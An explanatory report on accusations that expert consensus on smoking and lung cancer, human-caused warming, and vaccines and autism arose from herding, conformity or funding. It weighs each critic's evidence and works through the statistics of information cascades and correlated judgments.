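# Herding accusations against expert consensuses that later held up

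## The herding charge and the three findings it was made against

An expert consensus is broad agreement on a claim among the people who study the subject. Most people cannot check claims about lung tumours or the atmosphere, so they rely on this agreement, and discrediting it can do as much damage as discrediting the data. In a herding charge, the critic says that experts agree because they follow one another, their field or their funders, and that their agreement is therefore poor evidence. Critics have made this charge against the findings that smoking causes lung cancer, that human activity is warming the climate, and that neither the measles vaccine nor a mercury-based preservative causes autism. All three findings held up.

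### Four terms

*Scratching where it doesn't itch* (Cormick and Edelsztein, 2026) quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who defines a robust consensus as one in which "the vast majority of diverse inquirers" converge on a conclusion. A few dissenters, or a few cases of error or dishonesty, do not undo it. But a thousand researchers who share one method and one funder would not count as diverse. An everyday example is a car that four garages inspect separately, each finding the same worn brake disc.

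In an information cascade, people rationally copy earlier choices and so stop revealing what they know. Suppose the first few diners choosing between two neighboring restaurants happen to pick the one on the left. A later diner has heard slightly better things about the one on the right, but she reasons that so many people must know something, and goes left. Everyone behind her does the same. An onlooker then learns nothing from the twentieth diner's choice that he couldn't have learned from the first few.

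Under conformity pressure, people profess or adopt the majority view because disagreeing could hurt their social standing or career. For example, a junior employee who thinks a new product will fail says nothing in the meeting because the colleague who objected last time lost a promotion. Unlike the diner, the junior employee does not think the majority knows better.

Funding capture occurs when those who pay for research determine its conclusions, either directly or by selection. For example, a house seller who pays for the survey can keep hiring surveyors who tend not to find damp, and so get favorable reports without any surveyor lying.

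Something like a cascade does occur in medicine. Reich, Perl and colleagues (2011), in *Visualizing Clinical Evidence*, traced the sources of published statements about the incubation periods (the time between infection and symptoms) of nine respiratory viral infections. Half of the statements gave no source. The accepted figures rested on a small fraction of the available data, and for one disease the researchers could retrieve no empirical evidence. The figures may still have been right, but their frequent repetition did not mean there was much evidence behind them, and it is not absurd to suspect the same of some other medical consensus.

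### The charge as an argument

Philosophers use the term debunking argument for the claim that a belief lacks support because what caused it would have produced it whether or not it was true. The herding charge fits that pattern:

1. X explains the experts' agreement, where X is copying, pressure, money or some mixture of them.
2. X would have produced that agreement whether or not the claim was true.
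3. So the agreement is not evidence for the claim.

Critics usually focus on the first premise, but the second is harder to establish. Suppose every doctor in a hospital believes a drug lowers blood pressure because the same textbook said so. The textbook fully explains their agreement. But if its editors would have removed the passage had the trials failed, the doctors' agreement still depends on whether the drug works, and the second premise is false. Evidence that experts learn from each other, attend the same conferences or draw on the same grants is therefore not enough to establish the critic's conclusion. The second premise can also be partly true, in which case the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but still some evidence. How much weaker depends on how strongly the experts influenced one another.

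A critic who establishes herding has removed one reason for believing the claim but has given no reason for believing the opposite. Inferring that a belief is false from where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, illustrates it with the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the diagnosis is right, it casts no doubt on what Marx wrote, and anyone who wants to reject his views has to find flaws in the reasons he gave. Kahane also describes how some writers in the humanities and social sciences propose a surprising cause for a view, then treat that hypothesis as established, and then treat the view as discredited. Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, discuss the same problem in arguments that trace religious belief to unreliable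 mental processes, from which some critics conclude that the belief is unjustified and others that it is false.

The herding charge does not always commit the fallacy. A person who believes in human-caused warming because climate scientists agree on it is using their agreement as evidence, so it is fair to ask how they came to agree. The question hardly matters for someone who has gone through the temperature records and the physics. If the charge succeeded, it would be a reason to go back to the data, but not by itself a reason to accept the critic's view.

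### Denying the consensus and denying its worth

Two different attacks on consensus often share a name. In *Denying the Existence of Consensus or Denying its Probative Value*, Cormick and Edelsztein (2024) separate them by setting out how a layperson reasons: if experts agree on something, we are justified in believing it; experts agree on this; so we are justified in believing this. A critic can deny that the experts agree, or accept that they agree but deny that their agreement proves anything.

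On their account, from the 1950s on the tobacco companies mainly denied that experts agreed. By presenting the link between smoking and cancer as an open scientific dispute, the companies conceded, at least implicitly, that expert agreement would have counted. Political opponents of climate policy borrowed the method. In a memo, the consultant Frank Luntz advised the US Republican Party to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue, arguing that voters would change their views if they came to think the science was settled. The organisers of the Oregon petition, which they circulated in 1998 and 2007, also relied on the weight of scientists' opinions. They offered more than 30,000 signatures from supposed researchers who rejected human-caused warming, though the vast majority of signatories had never studied climatology.

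Many vaccine critics, by contrast, accept that doctors agree but attribute the agreement to drug-company money or a cover-up. Supporters of Andrew Wakefield, the British doctor whose 1998 study set off the fear that the measles vaccine causes autism, see him as a maverick whom the medical establishment punished for dissent, so every new statement against him confirms their suspicion. Believers in a flat Earth reject expert authority altogether. One of them made the herding charge plainly, telling a man with a master's degree in science that he was smart but "a parrot" who repeated what others had told him.

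Climate denial does not fit entirely into either category. In their 2024 paper, Cormick and Edelsztein say that some of it attacks the worth of the consensus, citing claims that climate scientists are biased because they profit from the money and attention their work brings, or that University of East Anglia emails made public in 2009 exposed a worldwide conspiracy. In *Scratching where it doesn't itch*, which they submitted a month earlier but published two years later, they group climate denial with tobacco and keep the other category for vaccine critics and flat-Earthers. The 2024 version seems better because it allows for critics who use both attacks. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, whom they cite in the 2024 paper, noticed that some climate sceptics say there is no consensus and also praise dissenters for heroically defying it, so it is safer to classify individual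 claims than whole movements.

A survey in which 97 percent of climate scientists agree is a good reply to someone who says they are divided. It does not answer a critic who says they agree because agreement is rewarded, since that critic already accepts that they agree. Evidence about how the agreement arose would help, as would evidence for the finding that does not depend on the agreement.

Some serious scholars also doubt the worth of expert agreement. Anderson proposes that laypeople rank supposed experts on a scale that runs from people with no training, through active researchers, to the leaders of a field, who hold prizes and society posts. The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman objects that such a scale gives power to whichever group "had captured the hierarchy of expertise". Cormick and Edelsztein answer that if a group captures a discipline only locally, experts elsewhere can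 still criticise it. They concede that this would not hold for a worldwide capture. If Lysenkoism, the false theory of heredity that the Soviet state imposed on its biologists, had spread to the whole profession, perhaps nobody inside it could have worked out a refutation after some years. Their reply is a fair answer to the general worry, but it does not tell an outsider how to recognise a captured field, which requires looking at particular cases.

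### How well the word fits

"Herding" is a later word, and this report uses it somewhat loosely for the older disputes. Critics of the tobacco finding wrote of propaganda and dogma. The complaint is much older than the word. The New Atlantis quotes Mark Twain's scorn for experts who "sit around and get up the Consensuses" and suppress new ideas.

The herding label fits best where a critic alleges copying or fear for one's career. It fits allegations about money a little less well, because a funder can shape a literature without any researcher following another. It fits conspiracy theories badly, because conspirators know the truth and coordinate to hide it, while members of a herd sincerely believe what they say, or at least have no plan. A critic can still substitute any of these allegations for X in the argument above, and the second premise then needs the same kind of support. Simply denying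 that experts agree is not a herding charge, so much of the tobacco industry's own campaign falls outside the term.

### The three findings

In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman devised a method for dating a consensus without expert judgment. It relies on scientists mostly citing papers they agree with. In a divided field, the papers form separate clusters that cite among themselves, and the clusters merge as the dispute ends. Critics objected that many citations are hostile and that the method cannot tell them from friendly ones. Shwed and Bearman replied in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012) that sorting the citations would bring back the expert judgment they had set out to avoid. The method can help date an agreement but cannot show what produced it, because a field full of copyists would also merge into one cluster.

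The claim about smoking is that cigarettes cause lung cancer, not just that smokers get the disease more often. According to the US National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, evidence of harm accumulated from the 1930s to the 1950s, and on 12 June 1957 Surgeon General Leroy Burney declared it the official position of the Public Health Service that the evidence pointed to a causal relationship. In January 1964 an expert committee that had reviewed more than 7,000 articles put the average smoker's risk of lung cancer at nine to ten times that of a non-smoker, and a heavy smoker's at twenty times or more. The research literature took longer to settle. Shwed and Bearman describe smoking research in the 1950s as cyclical, returning to the same questions, and The Conversation's *Exxon climate revelations are just part of a long history* attributes decades of further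 published debate to biased studies funded by tobacco companies. The year 1964 is therefore a better date for official agreement in the United States than for the end of published dispute. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization (WHO), now classes tobacco smoking as a cause of cancer in humans.

**Climate.** The claim is that human activity, chiefly burning fossil fuels, is the main cause of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. How much damage the warming will do and what governments should do about it are separate questions. According to an article in The Conversation, Shwed and Bearman's results show that scientists had settled the question of human causation by the early 1990s and that research then moved on to narrower problems, such as the behaviour of clouds. Its writers had found the same in their own analysis of climate papers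 from 1991 to 2011. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the research, was slower to state a firm conclusion. In 1995 it said only that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on climate. In 2021 it called it unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

**Vaccines.** The claim here is only that neither the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR) nor thimerosal causes autism. Thimerosal is a mercury-based preservative, and children's vaccines in the United States have contained almost none of it for over 25 years, according to the physician Mark Hicar in an interview on *Disabilities Beat* (Watkins, 2025). Vaccines do have side effects; MMR can cause fever and, rarely, a seizure brought on by the fever. The US Institute of Medicine concluded in 2004 that the evidence favoured rejecting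 a causal link with autism for both MMR and thimerosal, and in 2010 *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's study. Shwed and Bearman still listed vaccines and autism among contested cases in 2010. Two years later they described that research as flat, with researchers busy responding to irrelevant criticism from outside, which suggests that the dispute they had measured involved little disagreement among the researchers themselves.

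Official bodies now disagree publicly about the vaccine finding, unlike the other two. On 19 November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime campaigner against vaccines, changed its website to say that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, because studies have not ruled the possibility out. In *Cuidado con las afirmaciones falsas de los CDC sobre vacunas y autismo* (Rubio, 2026), experts call this a rhetorical trap, because no study can prove that an association is absent, but accumulated evidence can give good grounds for rejecting a hypothesis. The American Academy of Pediatrics told the CDC to stop spreading false claims, and the WHO restated in December that there is no causal link, according to *El movimiento antivacunas en EU pasa de las teorías de la conspiración* (Expansión,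 2026). The CDC revised its wording again in 2026, but in late July its website still called the statement not evidence-based, according to *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026).

The CDC changed its guidance on MMR less than the headlines suggested. In *CDC Quietly Rewrites Its Vaccine–Autism Guidance*, an article for the Brownstone Institute, an advocacy group, Demasi quotes the November text as still reporting "no association" between MMR and autism, with a high strength of evidence, while faulting the studies' methods. The agency expressed doubt mainly about the other vaccines that infants receive, citing earlier reviews that found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link. It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link. That accusation concerns the conduct of experts in the agency's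 own field.

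## What the accusers said and what evidence they offered

A herding charge has two premises: that copying, pressure or money explains the experts' agreement, and that the same causes would have produced it even if the claim were false. Most accusers offered evidence for the first premise, some of it good, but few offered any for the second. The statistician Ronald Fisher, one of the earliest accusers, showed little about why his opponents agreed, but he had a serious argument that their studies would have agreed whether or not smoking causes cancer.

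### Fisher and Little on smoking

Fisher had worked out much of the modern theory of experiments. He was also a pipe smoker and a paid consultant to the tobacco manufacturers. When the *British Medical Journal* called in 1957 for a campaign against cigarettes using "all the modern devices of publicity", he objected in letters that he later reprinted in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959). In the preface he called the warnings a "terrifying propaganda". In the letters he accused researchers of a "studied avoidance" of other explanations and warned against treating the question as "a matter of loyalty to a political ideology".

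Fisher's one detailed example of avoidance concerned inhaling. Austin Bradford Hill and Richard Doll, who ran the first large British study, had asked about 1,500 lung cancer patients and a similar number of other patients whether they inhaled. They found fewer inhalers among those with cancer. According to Fisher's *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958), they guessed that the patients had misunderstood the word, and then left the question off a questionnaire that some 40,000 British doctors answered. Fisher obtained the original counts and reworked them by level of smoking. Among men who smoked one to four cigarettes a day, 17 of the 38 non-inhalers were cancer patients. At the same proportion, the 24 inhalers would have included about 10.7 cancer patients, but there were only 7. Across all five smoking levels, he expected 444.6 cancer patients among the inhalers and counted 399. Dropping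 the question was probably a mistake, but researchers who thought the answers unreliable would have dropped it too, so the omission is weak evidence of zeal.

Fisher's stronger argument was about method. Nineteen investigations around the world had confirmed Hill's result, and Fisher dismissed them as "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind". No researcher could assign people at random to smoke or not, so every study was open to the same rival explanation, that some inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. If so, all nineteen would find more lung cancer among smokers even if cigarettes were harmless, and further surveys of the same kind would too. This is the second premise of the herding charge, applied to studies that share a method instead of researchers who share loyalties.

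To show that such a trait was possible, Fisher used data on twins. Of 51 pairs of identical male twins in Germany, 12 (24 percent) had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 non-identical pairs (52 percent). A writer in *New Scientist* objected that identical twins might simply copy each other more. Fisher answered with British figures for female twins. Of 27 identical pairs who had grown up apart, 4 differed, compared with 5 of the 26 pairs who had grown up together. This is decent evidence that genes influence smoking, but it does not bear on whether the same genes cause lung cancer. Fisher proposed that idea as something to investigate and did not claim it was proved.

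Jerome Cornfield and other American researchers gave the best reply in 1959, when they calculated how strong the trait would have to be. If it explained the whole difference in lung cancer and cigarettes explained none, it would have to be at least as many times more common among smokers as lung cancer is. For a ninefold risk, a trait carried by 10 percent of non-smokers would have to be carried by at least 90 percent of smokers. There was no evidence in the twin figures of a difference that large. Fisher was still right that repeating a study does not remove a flaw that every repetition shares, and his other anomalies, such as the faster rise of lung cancer in men than in women, were not resolved against him for decades.

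Clarence Cook Little, scientific director of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which the cigarette companies funded, made the accusation more bluntly. In *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory*, an address to a county cancer association, Little (1960) described some of his opponents as "crystallized and missionary in their belief". His evidence was that people working from the same statistics blamed smoking for anything from under 10 percent to 90 percent of lung cancer, which he took to mean that each estimate reflected its author's enthusiasm. But a spread that wide is, if anything, evidence against herding, because people who copy one another should arrive at similar numbers.

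Little also alleged that his opponents selected their evidence. Some mice had developed skin cancer after experimenters painted tobacco tar on their shaved backs. In other experiments, animals had inhaled actual smoke and none had developed lung cancer. He complained that his opponents publicised the first result and chose to "ignore or soft pedal" the second. His complaint about their campaigning may have been fair, but experiments on animals that live for two years are a poor guide to the effects of smoking for thirty years.

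Most of the address, however, listed puzzles. Americans smoked 30 percent more cigarettes per head than the British but had less than half the lung cancer death rate of England and Wales. British emigrants to South Africa and New Zealand had more lung cancer than native-born whites who smoked as much or more. These were real gaps in the theory at the time, but they have no bearing on why doctors had come to think that smoking causes cancer.

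### Three critics of the climate consensus

The novelist Michael Crichton (2003) attacked the idea of scientific consensus in *Aliens Cause Global Warming*, a lecture at the California Institute of Technology. He called consensus "the business of politics" and said that only reproducible results count in science. He listed cases in which the experts had been wrong. Doctors long denied that childbed fever was infectious, and they blamed a germ for pellagra, a disease of poor diet. Geologists rejected continental drift for fifty years. The list shows that experts can agree on something false, but not how often they do, because Crichton did not count the consensuses that turned out right. Further evidence also eventually changed the experts' minds in each case.

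Crichton's best evidence of conformity pressure came from the 1980s debate over whether smoke from a nuclear war would chill the planet, as Carl Sagan and others had warned. He quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought the science atrocious but asked "who wants to be accused of being in favor of nuclear war?" Dyson was a qualified expert explaining why others might keep quiet. Crichton had nothing so direct on climate change. He said that researchers win grants by delivering "findings that are desired by the patron", but he did not name one who had.

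He pointed to a 1995 draft by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which included a sentence saying that no study had positively attributed observed climate change to human causes. The final version dropped that sentence and referred instead to a "discernible human influence". Benjamin Santer, the chapter's lead author, answered that he had revised the text in response to reviewers' comments, as the panel's rules required.

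Skeptical Science's *Crichton's 'Aliens Cause Global Warming'*, a reply on a website that rebuts climate sceptics, objected that Crichton never defined consensus. The omission matters because consensus can come from several teams reproducing a result, in which case it does not conflict with the reproducible results he wanted. He also applied his pattern to a finding that held up. He called the official case that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer "openly fraudulent science", but three years later the US Surgeon General concluded that it does. Crichton's practical proposal was better than his argument. He wanted an institute that would pool money from industry, government and charities, so that investigators would not know who was paying them, and would have separate teams check each result.

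Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked in the field and gave a fuller account of how it could go wrong. In *Climate Science*, Lindzen (2008) argued that by the end of the 1960s scientists had come to feel that governments funded them out of fear and no longer out of gratitude. A field funded out of fear, he argued, has little reason to solve the problem it studies. He also argued that universities press for larger grants because they take overheads from each one. Finally, he wrote that small councils issue statements on behalf of societies with thousands of members, which allows a few committed people to speak for everyone.

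Some of these incentives surely exist, but it isn't obvious which conclusion they favor. If solving a problem ends the funding, climate scientists had a reason to keep the cause of warming uncertain rather than announce that they knew it. Lindzen might reply that alarm brings in funding regardless of what remains uncertain. That could explain why scientists would exaggerate the damage from warming, but less well why they agree on its cause.

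Lindzen's best argument was about corrections to data. Geophysical measurements always contain errors. If scientists look only for errors whose removal brings the data closer to their models, data and models will end up agreeing whatever the climate is doing, even if everyone is honest. This supports the second premise. Lindzen gave several examples, from estimates of tropical temperatures 50 million years ago to satellite readings of the upper atmosphere. But he chose the examples himself, and he conceded that the corrections in some of them were probably legitimate. To show a bias, he would have needed to count the corrections that went the other way. In the global surface temperature record, the adjustments together slightly reduce the long-term warming, mainly because they correct for changes in how ships measured sea temperature.

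Lindzen also said that an editor at *American Scientist* insisted he find a co-author to illustrate why his paper was wrong, so he published it elsewhere. In 2001 he and two colleagues reported what they called an iris effect, in which high tropical cloud cover shrinks as the surface warms, letting more heat escape. He says the journal then got a new editor, who ran a critique as a separate article, so the team's reply came out months later. Both stories come from one aggrieved party, but they are specific, and they suggest that dissenters had a harder time than others. Still, Lindzen published in a leading journal and other teams tested his idea, which would be odd in a field closed to dissent.

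The British journalist Christopher Booker took his theory from the psychologist Irving Janis. He wrote a long report for the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a group critical of climate policy, and a free-market blog reprinted its introduction as *Climate Groupthink* (Booker, 2018). Janis's three rules, as Booker described them, are that a group adopts a belief without properly appraising the evidence, then insists that all right-minded people share it, and then treats anyone who questions it with hostility.

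Booker gave many examples of the second and third rules, such as the habit of calling critics "deniers". But a group that had weighed the evidence carefully and grown tired of its critics would also claim a consensus and lose its temper. Only the first rule separates groupthink from justified agreement, and applying it requires examining the evidence. DeSmog's *Telegraph Columnist Christopher Booker’s Groupthink Report for Climate Science Denial Group GWPF* (2018), a reply on a campaigning website, disputed some of Booker's evidence. He had called a well-known reconstruction of past temperatures "widely discredited", and DeSmog said it had held up remarkably well.

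The theory was also a poor fit for a whole science. Janis mostly wrote about small groups of officials making decisions together, and he relied on case studies rather than experiments or surveys, according to an article in The Psychologist. In *Groupthink on Climate Change Ignores Inconvenient Facts* (FEE, 2018), a summary of his report, Booker described China and India's plans to keep increasing their emissions as the crux of the story. Those plans matter for climate policy but have no bearing on how scientists came to agree. Booker and Lindzen both emphasized a pause in warming after the mid-1990s. It did not last, and the ten years from 2015 to 2024 were the ten warmest on record.

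### The co-author network

The statistician Edward Wegman came closer than any of these critics to measuring herding. He examined the "hockey stick", a graph of Northern Hemisphere temperatures over the past thousand years, which Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes had estimated from tree rings, ice cores and corals. The line slopes gently down for about nine centuries and then rises sharply, and the IPCC featured the graph prominently in 2001. After two Canadians, Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, criticized its statistics, the staff of a US House committee asked Wegman whether the criticism was valid.

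The accusers were largely right about the statistics. Mann's team had used principal component analysis, which condenses many data series into a few that capture most of the variation. Analysts normally start by subtracting each series' average over the whole period, but Mann's team subtracted its average for 1902–1980. If a series has variance *s*², and its average for those years lies a distance *d* from its long-run average, its apparent variance becomes *s*² + *d*². A series with a variance of 1 and a shift of 2 units is then treated as if its variance were 5. The method therefore gives extra weight to hockey-stick-shaped series, which bend in the twentieth century. Wegman, Scott and Said confirmed the error in July 2006 in *Ad Hoc Committee Report on the ‘Hockey Stick’ Global Climate Reconstruction*.

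Wegman and colleagues then listed 43 researchers who had written papers with Mann and recorded which of them had also written with one another. They looked for cliques, groups in which everyone has published with everyone else. They found a closely connected field with Mann at its center, and concluded that supposedly independent studies "may not be as independent as they might appear". The Wall Street Journal went further and likened climate research to a "mutual-admiration society", in a passage that McIntyre's blog, Climate Audit, reposted in *WSJ* (2006).

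Mann was bound to be at the center, because the analysts had picked people who had worked with him, and the same procedure would put any scientist at the center of a network. Cliques are also easy to produce. A single paper with ten authors links every pair of them, which creates 45 links and a clique of ten. During preparations for the hearings, someone asked whether such an analysis existed for anyone else. Wegman later had a student map his own 101 co-authors, who formed very few cliques, probably because climate researchers pool field data and publish in large teams, while a statistician may write many papers with one student at a time.

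A dense network of co-authors, even if measured fairly, does not show shared error, because it would look the same if their temperature curve were correct. Co-authors pick up one another's methods and may review one another's papers kindly, so a mistake can spread more easily among them. To show that one has, a critic must find it, trace it through the papers and check whether the result holds without it. Wegman's team found a mistake but did not produce a corrected reconstruction. RealClimate's *The missing piece at the Wegman hearing* (2006), a reply on a blog Mann had helped to found, claimed that proper centering would have made no difference to the final result.

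The report's better argument for dependence was that many of the later reconstructions reused the same tree-ring and other series, so they were not fully separate checks on Mann's. An error in shared data can affect several studies even if their authors have never met. Wegman and colleagues were also right that researchers who relied so heavily on statistics had little contact with statisticians, and they judged that the field shared its data "haphazardly and grudgingly". But Wegman told Congress that well-regarded people get somewhat less scrutiny in his own discipline too, so lenient review was not peculiar to climate science.

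The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, had reviewed the same reconstructions a few weeks earlier, in a committee led by the climate scientist Gerald North. The committee had high confidence that the last decades of the twentieth century were warmer than any comparable period in the previous 400 years. It had less confidence in the estimates for earlier centuries but found the thousand-year claim plausible. It criticized the centering method but judged that the method had not unduly influenced the result. John Q (2006), in *Adventures in social network analysis*, called these conclusions broadly supportive of Mann, while Lindzen called the verdict on the earlier centuries baseless. The two reviews agreed more than their admirers suggested. Wegman's team said that Mann's analysis could not support the claims that the 1990s were the hottest decade of the millennium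 and 1998 the hottest year, and North's committee also had little confidence in claims about single decades and years. Neither result settles what is warming the planet now, and Wegman said that his team was not asked to assess the reality of global warming, according to DeSmog's *Edward J. Wegman*.

Wegman and three colleagues developed the network argument in a 2008 article in *Computational Statistics & Data Analysis*, which the journal retracted in 2011 because of plagiarism. SourceWatch, a campaigning wiki, describes the episode in its entry *Wegman Report*. The argument fails for the reasons above, not because of the plagiarism. Dismissing it because of its authors' conduct would repeat the mistake that many of the accusers made.

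### The University of East Anglia emails

In November 2009 someone copied more than a thousand emails from the university's Climatic Research Unit and put them online, where critics could read them. Phil Jones, the unit's director, had written of using a "trick" to "hide the decline". He had also written that he and a colleague would keep two papers he disliked out of the next IPCC report, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". In another email he asked a colleague to delete emails about an earlier stage of the panel's work. The emails were better evidence for the first premise than anything in Crichton or Booker.

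A House of Commons committee investigated the affair, and so did two panels that the university set up, one under Lord Oxburgh and one under Sir Muir Russell. The "decline" was in tree-ring density, which fell in some northern trees after about 1960 while nearby thermometers showed warming. For the cover of a 1999 report, Jones had replaced the later tree-ring data with thermometer readings. Russell's panel found the resulting graph misleading because nothing on it indicated the substitution. The IPCC's 2007 report cited both papers.

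The inquiries criticized secrecy most harshly. Russell's panel found a "consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness" at the unit and the university. The office that enforces Britain's freedom of information law said the university had mishandled requests for data, but the time limit for a prosecution had passed. Oxburgh's panel was surprised that researchers so dependent on statistics had not worked closely with professional statisticians. This was also one of Wegman's complaints.

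All three inquiries cleared the scientists of dishonesty in their research. Booker dismissed them as "supposedly 'independent'", with some reason, since the university had commissioned two of them. But Russell's panel also ran a check that does not depend on trusting the panel. It downloaded temperature readings from public archives, wrote its own program and within a couple of days had a global curve much like the unit's. If Jones and his colleagues had distorted the record to suit their views, an outsider starting from the raw readings should have got a different curve. The emails showed defensiveness, and in places something worse, but to support the second premise, the accusers needed evidence that this behaviour had affected the temperature record.

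### The vaccine accusations

In "Deadly Immunity", which *Rolling Stone* and the online magazine *Salon* published in June 2005, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. accused the government of colluding with drug companies to hide a link between autism and thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. He described a closed meeting in Georgia in 2000 where CDC officials, outside experts and vaccine makers discussed an unpublished study of thimerosal, and he quoted from the transcript.

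The meeting did take place, and early versions of the study had found associations between thimerosal and some developmental problems. Those associations weakened as the researchers refined the analysis, and the version they published in 2003 reported no consistent link with such problems and none with autism. Kennedy took the revisions as a sign of manipulation. But associations also weaken when researchers correct for real biases. For example, children who see doctors more often get both more vaccines and more diagnoses. The revisions alone cannot show whether the researchers manipulated the analysis or corrected it. A cover-up in Atlanta also would not explain why researchers in other countries did not find the link.

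The article also contained serious errors. Kennedy wrote that infants' mercury exposure was 187 times a federal safety limit, but the corrected figure was 40 percent above the limit. *Salon* published several corrections and withdrew the article in January 2011.

In 2014 Brian Hooker, a biochemical engineer and critic of vaccines, reanalysed data from a 2004 CDC study that had compared the vaccination dates of children with and without autism in the Atlanta area. He reported that among African American boys, those who had received the MMR vaccine before the age of three had more than three times the risk of autism. William Thompson, who co-wrote the CDC study, then said publicly that he and his co-authors had left out a statistically significant result about African American boys. He added that he would never advise parents against vaccinating.

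Thompson's statement is reasonable evidence that the CDC authors made a questionable choice about what to report. Hooker's result was much weaker. He split the children by race, sex and age at vaccination, and the more groups a researcher tests, the more likely one is to stand out by chance. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. He also analysed the data as though researchers had followed children forward in time, when they had started with children with autism and picked others for comparison.

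Some children may also have been vaccinated by a certain age because they already showed signs of autism, since preschool programmes for children with disabilities required vaccination. The CDC researchers had offered this explanation in 2004 for a smaller difference across the whole sample. *Translational Neurodegeneration*, which had published Hooker's reanalysis, retracted it within two months, citing undeclared competing interests and doubts about its methods.

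In November 2025 the CDC itself joined the accusers, saying that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link between vaccines and autism. If true, this would support the first premise. The CDC also complained that studies have not ruled out a link, but that supports neither premise, because it concerns how much proof to demand, not how experts came to agree. The agency's autism page then still carried the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk and a note explaining that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chairman of the Senate health committee.

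Critics of the vaccine consensus can now cite a government agency, but the agency's change of position is open to a debunking argument. Kennedy, by then health secretary, told The New York Times that he had personally ordered the new wording. He had held the critics' view for twenty years, and his order would have changed the agency's page whether or not vaccines cause autism.

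## How much agreement is worth when experts influence one another

Experts nearly always influence one another to some degree, so the useful question about a herding charge is how strong their agreement still is as evidence. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a doctor judges drugs correctly 70 percent of the time, her verdict that a drug works has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Someone who began at even odds should raise them to about 2.3 to 1, a probability of 70 percent. When pieces of evidence have independent errors, their likelihood ratios multiply.

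### A thousand followers

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed that a long run of identical choices may contain little information. Suppose doctors decide one after another whether to prescribe a new drug, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private hint, perhaps from a few of her own patients, that is right 70 percent of the time. Each sees earlier doctors' choices but not their hints. A doctor whose information is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

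The first doctor follows her hint. The second can infer that hint from her choice. He makes the same choice if his own hint agrees and tosses a coin if it conflicts. Suppose both have prescribed the drug. If the drug is good, the chance of this is 0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.595. If it is bad, the chance is 0.3 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195. The ratio is about 3.05, which outweighs the ratio of about 2.3 (0.7 / 0.3) for a single contrary hint, so the third doctor should prescribe the drug regardless of her own hint. The fourth doctor knows this, so he learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was, as is everyone after him.

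If the first two doctors choose differently, their hints cancel and the third is in the same position as the first. A cascade is therefore correct with probability 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 75 percent. For hints of accuracy *p*, the probability is *p*(*p* + 1)/[2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. Cascades also start quickly, and the chance that none has begun after ten doctors is about 1 in 2,400.

So if a thousand doctors prescribe the drug, the odds that it is good are only about 3 to 1, the same as after the first two. If just ten doctors had reported their hints independently and all ten had been favorable, the odds would have been (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. Watching a thousand colleagues raises a doctor's chance of being right from 70 percent to 75 percent. In a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate that a cascade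 gives people less than half of the improvement they could get from seeing one another's evidence, however accurate the hints are.

The model assumes that people see each other's choices but not the evidence behind them. If each doctor could read her predecessors' case notes, the hints would accumulate and the profession would eventually settle on the truth. Cascades also generally don't form when people can express small differences in opinion, such as by stating an exact dose, because each answer then reveals something about what that person knows. Scientists publish data and estimate the size of effects, so the model describes research less well than it describes signing a statement or repeating a textbook figure.

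Experts can still influence one another in research. Dellsén's *Consensus versus Unanimity* gives the example of René Blondlot, a renowned French physicist who announced in the early twentieth century that he had discovered a new radiation, N-rays. N-rays do not exist, but several other French physicists then reported seeing them, presumably because of his standing.

Cascades are also fragile. In the example, publishing one contrary hint would cut the odds from 3.05 to about 1.3, and the next doctor would again have reason to act on her own. With hints that are right 75 percent of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues put the chance of a correct cascade at 81 percent without public information and 98 percent with an average of ten public hints per thousand people. They suggest that a similar reversal happened in a New Mexico village, where 60 percent of growers had taken up a high-yielding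 hybrid corn by 1947. Two years later only 3 percent still grew it, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse.

Critics who allege herding have to say whether they mean a cascade or pressure to conform. A cascade doesn't get stronger as more people join it, whereas punishing dissenters makes conformity firmer over time. An agreement that has survived decades of published results, any of which could have overturned it, is therefore unlikely to be a cascade, but it might still come from pressure.

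### Counting correlated judgments

Most fields fall somewhere between a thousand independent experts and a thousand copyists. Suppose *n* experts each estimate some quantity, with errors of variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between one expert's error and another's. The variance of their average is then (σ²/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). An average of *m* fully independent experts would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgments:

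*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

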